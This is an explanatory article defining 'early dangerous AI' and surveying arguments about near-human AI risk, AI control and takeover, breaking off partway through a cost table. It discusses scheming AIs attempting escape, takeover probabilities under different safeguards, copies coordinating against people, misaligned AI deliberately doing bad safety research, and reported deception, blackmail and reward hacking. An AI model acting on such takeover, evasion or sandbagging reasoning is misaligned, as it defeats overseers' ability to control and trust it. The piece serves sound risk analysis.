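# Defining early AI systems that are useful and dangerous but not far beyond human ability

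## Why risk analysts separate near-human AI from superintelligence

Early dangerous AI refers to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that would be very useful, especially for research, and dangerous without special safeguards, but not far better than the best human experts across the board. Superintelligence, or wildly superhuman AI, would be far better than those experts at nearly all mental work. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe treat the two separately because the weaker systems will probably come first, and because safeguards that contain an AI of roughly human ability may be useless against a superintelligence. Looser names for the weaker systems include "early transformatively useful AI" and "human-level-ish AI".

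### Misalignment, AI research and takeoff

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a large network on human writing, then on tasks, rewarding the results they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting habits are only partly the ones they wanted. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likens this process to growing something rather than building it. He lists behaviours that developers have already seen, including deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software around a task. Testing may also miss some faults, since models behave differently in different circumstances.

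Odd behaviour can make a program a nuisance, but it takes a further argument to show that the program could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the usual argument before disputing it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). According to that argument, superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is worth money and because training may produce it unintentionally. It concludes that the outcomes such systems aim for would probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, since useful goals that do not end in extinction appear hard to find and instil.

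Amodei rejects the strongest version of this reasoning, that training inevitably produces power-seeking AI, as a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. Amodei's own worry rests on a weaker claim. Developers keep finding strange behaviours in their models. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, which could be enough to make a very capable system dangerous. Both arguments are about AI at or beyond the top of the human range, and neither settles how much danger comes from an AI about as able as a good engineer.

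AI R&D is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable, including writing training code, designing experiments, and running them on large numbers of chips. Risk analysts give it special attention because of a feedback loop, in which an AI that helps with AI R&D leads sooner to a better AI, which helps more. Amodei reported in 2026 that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already substantially speeding up work on its successors. He thought the company might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

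A compute bottleneck slows this loop, because experiments need computing power as well as labour, and extra labour does not create extra chips. Ryan Greenblatt (2024) argues in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* that if AI were as useful to a company as having its staff work five times faster, its research would not necessarily go five times faster. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep misaligned AI from doing harm.

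Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to wildly superhuman AI. It would be faster with a stronger feedback loop and a weaker compute bottleneck. Early dangerous AI falls in the period before takeoff ends, and researchers disagree about whether that period will last long enough to matter.

### Three conditions

A system has to meet all three conditions to belong to the class, and each of them shuts out something different.

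The term *very useful* excludes ordinary tools such as spam filters, translation programs and assistants that tidy up emails, which save people time without changing how fast science moves. If one of these turned out to be unsafe, its owner could switch it off and lose little. An AI that greatly speeds up research is harder to give up, particularly for a company whose rivals have one too, and it could also do much of the work of making later AI safe. Its usefulness is therefore part of the risk, because it makes somebody likely to deploy the system despite doubts about it.

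*Dangerous by default* means that the AI would likely be able to cause a catastrophe if its aims were bad and its developer deployed it without special safeguards. The condition concerns ability, so an AI with entirely good aims can still meet it. Banks similarly limit what employees with vault keys could steal, without assuming that any of them is a thief. The condition excludes harmless systems, including very valuable ones. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can change a whole branch of biology, but it has no means of pursuing any aim.

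The phrase *not wildly superhuman* excludes superintelligence. Speed, low cost and exceptional ability in a few fields do not by themselves make a system superintelligent. Chess programs, for example, have been better than every human player for many years. An AI that wrote code a hundred times faster than a person, but planned and persuaded about as well as an able adult, would still belong to the class.

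Risk analysts set an upper limit because forecasting fails somewhere above it. Greenblatt writes that it is very hard to say much at all about AI that greatly outdoes humans at virtually all mental work. Anyone designing a safeguard needs some idea of what the AI can do. If the AI has roughly expert ability, a company can hire experts to play its part and see whether they get past the monitoring, but it can't test for a superintelligence this way because no human could play that part.

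There may never be a real system that meets all three conditions at once. AI might become dangerous before it becomes very useful. It might also become very useful only once it is far beyond human ability, in which case no system would fit the definition.

### What "human-level AI" and "AGI" leave open

Familiar terms do not distinguish this class of systems from others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, a definition broad enough to cover systems with very different abilities.

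Two analysts can agree on every fact and still give different estimates of "the risk from human-level AI" because they use the term for different systems. Suppose both think that AI with the all-round ability of a competent engineer carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the "powerful AI" of Amodei's essay carries a 30 per cent risk. (The percentages are invented for this example.) Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. If one analyst takes "human-level AI" to mean the engineer-level system and the other takes it to mean Amodei's, the first will answer 2 per cent and the second 30 per cent. Two people can also both say 10 per cent and think they agree, even though they have different systems in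 mind.

In practice, people use "AGI" about this loosely. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, used it for something well short of superintelligence when he reassured a critic on his forum page, *Buck's Shortform*, that the subject was only "making AGI" and not wildly superintelligent AI. Greenblatt observes that some people instead reserve "AGI" for AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything a remote worker can do, but prefers to coin a separate term for that level. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticizes remarks by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who had compared AGI to the transistor, a cheap thing that spreads into everything. It argues that no natural, narrow level of ability called AGI exists, and that even among "roughly human" systems it matters enormously which humans they resemble, and in which respects.

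Real systems are hard to place on a single scale because their abilities are uneven. Greenblatt's sketch of an early, moderately useful AI has the general cleverness of a junior software engineer, with enormous knowledge and speed, but it sometimes does really stupid things. It is above human level on some measures and below it on others, and nobody could tell from an average whether it could slip past a security team. Greenblatt also considers describing AI levels purely by how intelligent the systems seem, but rejects this as the standard method because people already disagree radically about such judgements.

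Amodei takes the same lesson and begins the discussion of risk by specifying the level of AI in question. But "powerful AI" is still hard to judge against the three conditions. It is very useful and, by Amodei's account, would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Much of its advantage comes from speed and number of copies, which do not count towards being wildly superhuman. But it is also more skilled than the most capable humans at every task it can do through a computer, and the definition does not specify by how much. The system is at the top of the class of early dangerous AI if the margin is small, and outside the class if it is large. Some vagueness probably has to stay, because even careful wording does not always settle whether a system belongs to a class. Still, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen advises writers on AI risk that it is often best to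 replace a muddled concept with a crisper one, while admitting that none of the better concepts is fully crisp.

### Where the class came from

Analysts treated near-human AI as its own problem before they tried to define it exactly. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, distinguishes an initial alignment problem, which developers solve when they first have AI that is very powerful, "human-level-ish" and safe. According to the essay, aligning AI at that level could plausibly be easy, even trivial, or fiendishly hard. Either way, the answer would not automatically apply to later systems.

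Redwood Research drew the same distinction when it considered safeguards that limit what an AI could do if it were misaligned. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that such safeguards could work for the first transformatively useful AIs, but says explicitly that they would not work for arbitrarily powerful ones.

The three conditions appear together in a post from about 2024, in which Shlegeris expressed interest in risk from AIs "just powerful enough to be extremely useful and dangerous-by-default", adding in brackets that these would not be wildly superhuman. Shlegeris limited the subject to risk from scheming, in which AIs covertly work against their developers. The developers also had to be making a reasonable effort, perhaps the equivalent of spending a tenth of their budget on preventing catastrophe, and using roughly the safety techniques already known.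 These further limits narrow the risk under study but not the class of AI, because a developer's carelessness does not make its system less capable.

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the forum, wanted a measurable criterion and asked whether AI would account for 1 to 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the world economy when these systems arrived. Greenblatt replied with a different measure, AI that could make machine-learning research thirty times faster at less than twice the cost. By the end of 2024, Greenblatt had also published the longer scheme of levels, because people discussing misalignment kept needing to refer clearly to a particular level of ability. The scheme was meant partly for discussing which safety measures would work at each level.

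Shlegeris gives an example of why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose a scheming near-human AI has a 1 per cent chance of escaping from a fairly careless company each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the first *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first exceeds one half at the 69th attempt. Shlegeris suggests that the staff would probably have caught the AI trying long before then, and would know that they had a schemer. Pressure from competitors might lead them to keep using it anyway. Techniques for detecting schemers would then add little, and the company would mainly need ways to limit the damage. The 1 per cent is a guess, and Shlegeris says only that it would not be shocking. But the reasoning depends on the chance being low. If it were 90 per cent, as it might be for a superintelligence, the company would be unlikely to see even one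 failed attempt.

One forum regular, habryka, thought near-human AI deserved less attention and expected such systems to escape fairly often but achieve little, because an escaped AI would struggle to get the computing power to train itself further or run many copies. On this view, early schemers would probably pose no catastrophic risk, and preventing their milder harms was not the important work. The disagreement is partly about what an escaped AI could do and partly about which AI is under discussion. A system that could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards is not dangerous by default, so it falls outside the class Shlegeris described.

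The commenter Orpheus16 raised a harder problem. In the commenter's example, a company has successfully contained a future model, "GPT-8", and wants its help aligning the next one, "GPT-9", but a less cautious rival is two months behind. The company has about two months to get the help it needs from GPT-8 before it must either move on to the more dangerous model or lose its lead. Containing GPT-8 does not solve this problem. Shlegeris agreed. The claim that control was easy covered only the risk that near-human schemers would directly cause a catastrophe.

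So a low risk estimate for early dangerous AI is compatible with a high one for the years that follow, provided both sides know which systems count as early dangerous AI. Researchers and companies have tried to define this class by whether an AI could take over, how much it speeds up machine-learning research at a given cost, how much it accelerates research labour, what share of jobs, wages or output it accounts for, and whether it crosses the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

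## AI that could take over without safeguards but not with them

One definition of early dangerous AI covers systems that could take over the world if nobody restrained them, but not if good safeguards were in place. Some AI no smarter than a person would qualify, which may seem odd because no single person could take over the world.

### What "dangerous by default" means

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has a "dangerous rogue option" if it could act to gain power that its developers did not intend it to have, with a more than trivial chance of success. People are in a "vulnerability condition" if AI systems would have such options unless somebody actively worked to remove them. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unclear what counts as making no effort, but suggests imagining a highly incautious developer who does not worry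 about rogue behaviour at all.

The vulnerability is local if an AI could, for example, interfere with its own training but could not escape or seize power. It is global if a failure has a more than trivial chance of leading to humanity permanently losing control. "Dangerous by default" means nearly the same as global vulnerability but is stricter, because the AI has to be *likely* to be able to cause a catastrophe. An AI with a 5 per cent chance of taking over a world without safeguards would meet Carlsmith's condition for global vulnerability but would not be "dangerous by default". People who consider a 5 per cent chance of takeover unacceptable will therefore prefer Carlsmith's wording.

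Carlsmith's condition also covers groups of AIs. He counts each running copy of a model as a separate AI, so a million copies working together may be dangerous even if one copy is harmless. Whether a model is dangerous by default depends on both what each copy can do and how many copies its developer runs.

Developers can reduce the danger by shaping an AI's motivations, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or by shaping what it can do, which he calls option control. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that theft is wrong and make it hard to get away with. Countermeasures are a form of option control, so they can work whatever the AI's motivations are.

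### The argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained how AI of human ability could threaten everyone. His essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, appeared on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky supposes only that an AI can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that outwits humanity or invents overpowering weapons. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that all such AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, and asks whether they would succeed.

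The argument relies on the fact that an AI costs far more to train than to run. Software has always been a bit like this. Microsoft spent a great deal developing Windows, but a customer can run it on a cheap computer. When an AI's training ends, the developer still owns or rents the chips used for it, and can use them to run copies of the finished system.

Karnofsky takes his figures, with some adjustments, from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The number of copies then follows from two divisions:

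- 10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time for one copy.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, and 10¹⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million years of running time.

The computing power that trained one system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. It is also roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion (65 per cent of 7.9 billion).

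This comparison probably understates the amount of labour, because it uses the number of workers rather than the hours they work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If the copies think at human speed and run for all 8,760 hours of the year, they do as much work as nearly 1.4 billion full-time employees. They could also earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they have, and Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach the billions.

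The count is a ratio of two very uncertain figures, and a tenfold error in either changes the result tenfold. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same chips would run about 32 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would raise his total, since they also imply a higher training cost. A reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent its whole budget on training and could not afford to rent the chips again. Karnofsky replied that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

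Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, made a similar estimate for a real company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They started from the text that OpenAI's models produce, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. From this and figures on ChatGPT's use, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

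Denain and colleagues then needed to know how many tokens make up a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and 19 trillion divided by 240,000 is about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, they estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

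The estimate of 7 million "digital workers" covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. Those were only some of the tasks that employees do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. Even so, 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies.

Karnofsky's total is much larger mainly because he assumed a much larger stock of chips. At 10²⁵ operations a day, OpenAI's chips would take about 270 years to perform 10³⁰ operations. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky supposed, those chips could run only about 1.2 million copies at once.

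The gap is closing, though. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so the same money also buys more AI labour. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the build-out of AI chips could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Karnofsky's claim about numbers seemed far-fetched in 2022 but now looks like the strongest part of his argument. It is still unclear whether so many copies could act together against people, and whether they could keep control of the chips they run on.

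### Speed, coordination and a place inside AI companies

A copy that thinks ten times faster uses roughly ten times as much computing power each second, so the chips that run 300 million copies at human speed would run about 30 million at ten times that speed. The total amount of work stays the same, but the faster copies finish sooner when steps have to happen in order. At ten times human speed, a project that would take a team of people a year takes about five weeks, so the humans who might need to respond to it have only five weeks to do so.

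Coordination matters more than population size, because a large population is dangerous only if its members act together. Humanity's 5 billion people of working age have never all worked toward one goal. Copies of one model can coordinate more easily because they are likely to have similar long-term goals. If one copy is misaligned, the others very probably are too. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five different models has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 100,000. For five copies of one such model, it is close to 10 per cent.

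Copies of the same AI may not cooperate, even if they have similar goals. Carlsmith points out that copies could be selfish, each wanting power for itself, and compares them to clones of a psychopathic egoist. Copies also need a way to coordinate, and a developer can monitor their communication. Cooperation is harder for AIs from different companies, because they may have different goals and any bargain would leave each with a smaller share of the gains. These AIs may still share some faults if their developers use similar training methods.

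In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky gave this obstacle more weight than he had before, guessing that many of the difficulties for AIs attempting a takeover would lie in coordinating with each other, particularly across companies. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

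Near-human AI would also start from an unusually good position, because AI systems already work inside the companies that build their successors. A gifted human criminal would first have to get into the institutions that matter. Even if a misaligned AI were far too weak to win an open conflict, it could begin by trying to influence the next generation of AI, which would be more capable and might share its aims.

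The usual objections to the idea that AI could take over are that it has no body, that people can switch it off, and that rival AIs would hold each other in check. Cold Takes answers the first objection by comparing AI to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet, and argues that people would be right to worry if those humans were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Such a population could earn money, recruit allies and operate machines from a distance.

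Karnofsky grants that the off switch would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large enough population to find a way to protect itself from shutdown. He offers possible examples rather than evidence, and this is probably the weakest step in his argument. He also grants that a balance of power between AIs is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology. That answer fails if the AIs side with each other against people, which he assumes they do. His essay is therefore good evidence about what a united population of AIs could do, but provides little evidence about how likely they are to unite.

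Karnofsky doubts that running only a few copies of an AI is safer. If the world is full of chips that could run human-level AI but do not, one escaped AI with access to some of them could multiply with little competition. Karnofsky compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for sparks, an image from the researcher Carl Shulman. Limiting the number of copies is therefore a safeguard only if somebody also controls the unused chips.

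### The case that near-human AI is too weak

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks AI will be most dangerous somewhat later, when it is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He reaches this view by asking how much people would have to spend on safety at each level of ability.

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) calls this cost a safety tax. It is the ratio *S*/*C*, where *C* is a technology's capability and *S* is the safety needed to keep its risk acceptable, both measured in money. If developers have spent 10 billion dollars on capability and need to spend 1 billion on safety, the tax is 10 per cent. Cotton-Barratt thinks that people would manage fairly easily if the tax never rose above 0.1 per cent, but that they would need very serious coordination if safety ever required a thousand times the investment in capability.

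The tax can change as a technology improves. Engineers can solve some problems almost once and for all, as when they learned to build with fire-resistant materials. In computer security, however, each advance gives attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep working. The tax starts low because a weak technology needs little protection. It eventually settles at a constant level, when nothing important is left to discover about making the technology more capable or safer. Before then, people have to do the research that will make it safe as well as carry out the safety measures. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects the tax to peak somewhere in between, though he allows that there could be several peaks, or none above the final level.

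Cotton-Barratt's companion post, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), applies this to AI and puts early human-level systems well before the peak. He sees few ways for them to threaten humanity's survival. Like the forum writer habryka, he doubts that an escaped AI could get enough computing power to achieve much, and he thinks it would struggle to set up a large organization in secret. An AI could instead stay inside a company and steer it towards the AI's own ends. But the company has much more physical power and can watch for this, so the AI would have to know far more about the situation than the company did. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if things went badly at this stage, the damage would probably stop short of an existential catastrophe.

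These arguments are weaker objections to the idea of early dangerous AI than they first seem. The last obstacle, a company that scans for misbehaviour, is a safeguard. If near-human AI is fairly safe because companies watch it closely, then it may well be dangerous by default and under control, as the takeover definition requires. The obstacles facing an escaped AI are a stronger objection, because they would exist even if no company took special precautions. But Cotton-Barratt is writing about existential catastrophe, and an AI might be dangerous by default simply because it could cause a catastrophe that didn't end humanity or its prospects.

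Cotton-Barratt says he is not especially confident about where the peak lies. He also does not want people to neglect early human-level AI, which he considers the first stage with appreciable risk, and he notes that nobody can go back and deal with it later.

Writers on an AI forum have had a similar argument about AI only slightly smarter than humans. One expected such systems to automate a great deal of labour but not to pose a serious catastrophic risk, partly because a rational AI would see that attacking made no sense. It would still need people to maintain power stations and data centres, and it would lose any physical contest if caught. This writer thought opponents tended to rely on weak claims: that AIs could easily manipulate people on a huge scale, that radical superintelligence would follow within weeks or months, or that slightly superhuman AI could quickly invent terrible weapons.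 The writer accepted, however, that faulty AI might cause local disasters.

Another participant answered that keeping data centres running does not take much, and that AI could develop better robots over months or years. A longer reply set aside the question of mass death and argued that misaligned AI could gain substantial power without any robots, from inside or outside an AI company, and might then use it to influence later, stronger AI. An AI that was building its successor as fast as possible could also make it dangerous for people to slow down, even if they badly needed more time to make their own systems safe. Its writer was not sure that the AI would gain much this way and called the scenario "at least somewhat spooky", which seems a fair description given the strength of the evidence.

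The two sides were partly answering different questions, since slightly superhuman AI might be unable to kill everyone but still able to gain enough power to affect what happens next. They also made different assumptions about safeguards. The sceptic expected other AIs to monitor any AI that might misbehave. The longer reply agreed that a misaligned AI would probably find it hard to get past substantial countermeasures, but expressed much less confidence that this would hold if people did not try very hard. Both positions allow for an AI that is dangerous only when people are careless.

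### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes a stage of AI development that he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems at this stage are capable enough to improve safety radically, provided that people can get them to do the work. But given the countermeasures that people have in place, the systems have no option for disempowering humanity that has more than a trivial chance of success.

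Carlsmith includes three things in improving safety: technical research on making AI behave well, judging how risky a system is, and being able to hold back AI development when it becomes too dangerous. AI could help with each of these, for instance by running tests, securing the world's software or helping rival countries reach verifiable agreements. The sweet spot may begin at a different level of ability for each kind of help, since an AI might be good enough to assist negotiators before it is good enough to do alignment research.

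This class overlaps with early dangerous AI but is not identical to it. Suppose a single scale measures capability, which is an oversimplification. Let *U* be the level at which AI can radically improve safety, *D* the level at which it could take over an unprotected world, and *D\** the level at which it could take over despite countermeasures. The sweet spot runs from *U* to *D\**, while AI that could take over without safeguards but not with them runs from *D* to *D\**. If *U* comes before *D*, some AI in the sweet spot is very useful and harmless even without safeguards, and there is nothing to worry about for a while. If *U* falls between *D* and *D\**, all of the sweet spot is dangerous by default. If *U* comes after *D\**, there is no sweet spot.

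Better countermeasures raise *D\** and so widen the sweet spot. AI can help build them, and Carlsmith hopes to use this to create a feedback loop. A safe AI helps improve the safeguards, which makes it safe to use a somewhat stronger AI, which can help more. But the same AI also speeds up AI R&D, and if the R&D loop runs faster than the safeguards loop, developers will leave the sweet spot before the safeguards can catch up.

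Carlsmith suggests that if people can hold back AI development for only a limited time, they may do best to spend that time inside the sweet spot. Suppose they can pause for six months. If they pause early, when AI only doubles the output of safety researchers, they get a year's worth of research. If they wait for the sweet spot, and AI by then multiplies that output by ten, they get five years' worth. (These figures are also invented.) If they wait still longer, the AI may be more productive, but it will also be able to take over despite safeguards, and they will have to trust it while it works.

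Karnofsky has a similar hope for what he calls the "human-level-ish" stage. If people could make takeover very hard at that stage, they might get a lot of useful work out of AI before superintelligence arrived, perhaps "millions of person-years" in a few months, according to 80,000 Hours. The number of chips would allow this, since 7 million digital workers would do 1.75 million person-years of work in three months. But much of this labour would be of little use if the AIs could do only part of a researcher's job, or if the research had to wait for slow experiments.

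Carlsmith is not fully convinced by his own suggestion. He points out that the capacity for restraint may not be fixed, because an early pause could make a later one easier by giving governments and companies practice at coordinating and institutions they could use again. He also thinks people are right to be suspicious of a plan to race towards danger and stop at the last second, since the companies may have too much momentum by then. Spending time in the sweet spot is also frightening, because the countermeasures may be all that prevents the AIs there from taking over.

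There may be no sweet spot to pause in, or AI development may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Joe Rogero has argued that no usable sweet spot exists. Even if the sweet spot lasts for years, people might fail to get good safety work out of the AIs. They might be unable to tell good research from bad, or misaligned AIs might do honest work on everything except safety.

### The spicy zone

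Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone can contain AI up to superintelligence. If people keep building more capable systems, they will eventually build some that could take over despite every safeguard. He calls this stage, beyond the sweet spot, the "spicy zone". AI can still help with safety at this stage, but people depend on it choosing not to take over, so they must already have made real progress on shaping its motivations.

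The spicy zone covers a wide range of danger. At one end, a takeover would require many AIs to cooperate on a difficult plan with a modest chance of success. At the other, a single AI could take over easily and in many ways. The difference matters because an AI that might fail has something to lose. Carlsmith compares it to an employee thinking about stealing $10 million from her company. She has to weigh the money against how much she likes her present life, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

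Safeguards can help even when they cannot rule out a takeover. As a rough illustration, suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −50 and carrying on with its work at 20. If its chance of success is *p*, attempting a takeover is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which exceeds 20 only when *p* is greater than about 47 per cent. A safeguard that cut the chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent would therefore make this AI prefer to keep working. It would not put the AI back in the sweet spot, because a 30 per cent chance of taking over the world is not trivial. Nor would it deter an AI that did not mind failing. Developers cannot look up these values, and Carlsmith does not assume that real AIs calculate in this way.

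### How the same model can leave the sweet spot

The limits of the sweet spot depend on countermeasures, so nobody can tell whether a model is inside it by examining the model alone. An example with invented percentages shows how much the surroundings matter. In this example, the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, never change. To take over, it would have to escape its developer's control, build up resources, and overcome the human response. The chance of a takeover is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two. Any chance above 1 per cent counts as more than trivial.

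| Situation | Gets outside control | Builds up resources | Overcomes the response | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special safeguards | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Full safeguards | 2% | 25% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Developer's security lapses | 90% | 25% | 20% | 4.5% |
| No special safeguards, but a well-defended world | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.8% |

The model is clearly dangerous by default, since it would probably take over an unprepared world. With full safeguards, its chance of taking over is one in a thousand, and if it is useful enough, it belongs in the sweet spot. If the developer fell behind a rival and dropped its strict security to save time, the chance would rise to 4.5 per cent, and the model would no longer be in the sweet spot, although it had not become any more capable. Theft could have the same effect, because a stolen copy run with no precautions would be outside the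 sweet spot even if the original stayed in it under full safeguards.

John, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, pointed out that each developer has its own limit on what it can run safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them, not only the most careful one. A company can therefore be right that its own model is in the sweet spot, and the same model can still endanger the world if another developer runs it. Carlsmith replied that he had left such complications out to keep the picture simple.

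In the last row of the table, no developer takes any special care, but the rest of the world has become very hard to attack. The model's chance of takeover falls below 1 per cent, so it is no longer dangerous by default. Carlsmith's hope that AI could help secure the world's computers is partly a hope for this kind of change. A model could therefore be dangerous by default at release and stop being so a few years later. The reverse could also happen if people connect more of the economy to AI and give it more to seize.

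A claim that an AI is "dangerous but controllable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is running the AI, how many copies there are, and what defences surround them. Researchers also cannot safely measure the chance of takeover by letting an AI try. Usefulness is easier to measure, and several proposed definitions start with how much an AI speeds up research.

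## Thirty times faster research for less than twice the cost

In a reply to Matthew Barnett, Greenblatt defined early dangerous AI as systems that could make machine-learning research 30 times faster "with less than a 2x increase in marginal costs". Nearly all modern AI comes from machine learning, which trains programs on data. A team working 30 times faster would do 15 years of work in six months.

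Greenblatt attached several qualifications to the definition. They matter, because the same AI could pass or fail depending on how somebody measured the speed-up.

### What the qualifications do

The speed-up is relative to how researchers worked at the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Without a fixed starting point, a company would compare each new model with the one its staff were already using. If five models in a row each doubled the speed of research, research would become 32 times faster, but each model would count as only a twofold speed-up and none would meet the definition. But the baseline gets harder to reproduce every year. Testing the definition now would require a comparison team using the tools of 2023, and researchers who have spent years relying on AI to write code may be slower without it than they were before they had it.

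Greenblatt also measures the speed-up on a fixed research task, comparing two teams trying to reach the same result when only one has the new AI. The result might be a training method that needs a tenth less computing power. A better model also gives researchers better experiments to do, so a team might learn twice as much each month without anybody working faster, but Greenblatt does not count that gain.

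An AI counts as capable of the speed-up if it could deliver it by trying, even if it doesn't try. This matters because a misaligned AI might deliberately do bad work on some research, such as methods for catching misaligned AI. Developers who judged it by results alone would then wrongly conclude that it was too weak to belong to the class.

Slowdowns caused by safety precautions do not disqualify an AI either. Suppose an AI could make a team 40 times faster, but the company has a person read every code change before it runs, which cuts the gain to eightfold. The AI still belongs to the class, just as an AI restrained only by good safeguards is still dangerous by default. Otherwise a company could move its system out of the class by guarding it more closely. But this makes the definition harder to apply, because the company can observe only the eightfold gain and has to estimate the fortyfold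 one.

Greenblatt sets aside changes in wages and in the price of computing power. If AI this useful arrived, companies would want more chips to run it, and the price of chips might triple. An AI that added $800,000 to a monthly budget of $1 million would then add $2.4 million, and could drop out of the class even though the AI itself hadn't changed. Greenblatt suggests that rising wages might cancel this out by making work without AI more expensive, but is unsure how to model the situation. Even with wages and chip prices fixed, an AI's place in the class depends partly on what it costs to run, so an expensive model could enter the class months after its release if engineers find a way to run it on far fewer chips.

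Greenblatt adds that it might be important to average the speed-up over six months to a year, since research progresses unevenly. An AI might write the code for an experiment in an afternoon instead of a month, but the experiment might still take three weeks to run. The team would then be dozens of times faster at writing the code but only a little more than twice as fast over the whole job. However, a company that gets 15 years of research done in six months will probably build a better AI during that time, so a long average will cover several systems instead of only the one being assessed.

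### A limit on the project or on the monthly bill

It is unclear whether the cost limit applies to a project's total cost or to its monthly spending, and this makes a thirtyfold difference to how much a team may spend. Without the AI, a project that takes 30 months at $1 million a month costs $30 million. With the AI, it takes one month. If the limit applies to the total cost, that month may cost up to $60 million. If it applies to monthly spending, the month may cost only $2 million, so the research has to become 15 times cheaper as well as 30 times faster.

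Greenblatt's wording partly supports both readings. In economics, marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If the unit is a piece of research, the limit applies to the cost of each project. But Greenblatt also explains the definition by describing a team that becomes 30 times faster while its cost less than doubles, and a team's cost usually means what it spends each month or year.

Limiting the cost of the whole project leaves a lot of money for the AI. If the original budget was split evenly between computing power for experiments and staff time, each cost $15 million. The experiments still cost $15 million if the team runs them all in one month, provided it can rent the extra chips at the old price. Keeping the original staff for that month costs another $500,000. That leaves up to $44.5 million for AI labour, nearly three times what the staff would have cost over the full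 30 months.

So an AI could meet this version of the definition while costing much more than the people it replaced. The team would be paying for speed, which is hard to get by hiring more people. Employing thirty times as many researchers for one month would cost no more in wages than employing the original staff for 30 months, but they would all have to learn the project first, and many would then wait for each other's results.

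A limit on monthly spending is much harder to meet, because the team has to pay for 30 months of experiments in one month. Let *s* be the share of the original budget that pays for experiments, so that 1 − *s* pays for everything else, mainly staff. To finish in a thirtieth of the time, the team must run its experiments 30 times faster, which takes 30 times as much computing power each month. Even if the AI's labour is free, the new monthly bill, as a multiple of the old one, is:

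(1 − *s*) + 30*s* = 1 + 29*s*

This is less than 2 only if *s* is less than 1/29, or about 3.4 per cent. The table shows the cost of the 30-month project, still assuming free AI labour, for teams that spend different shares of their budget on experiments. Because the project now takes one month, the monthly bill is also the total cost.

| Share of original budget spent on experiments | Bill for the month | Within the $2 million monthly limit? | Within the $60 million project limit? |
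|---|---|---|---|
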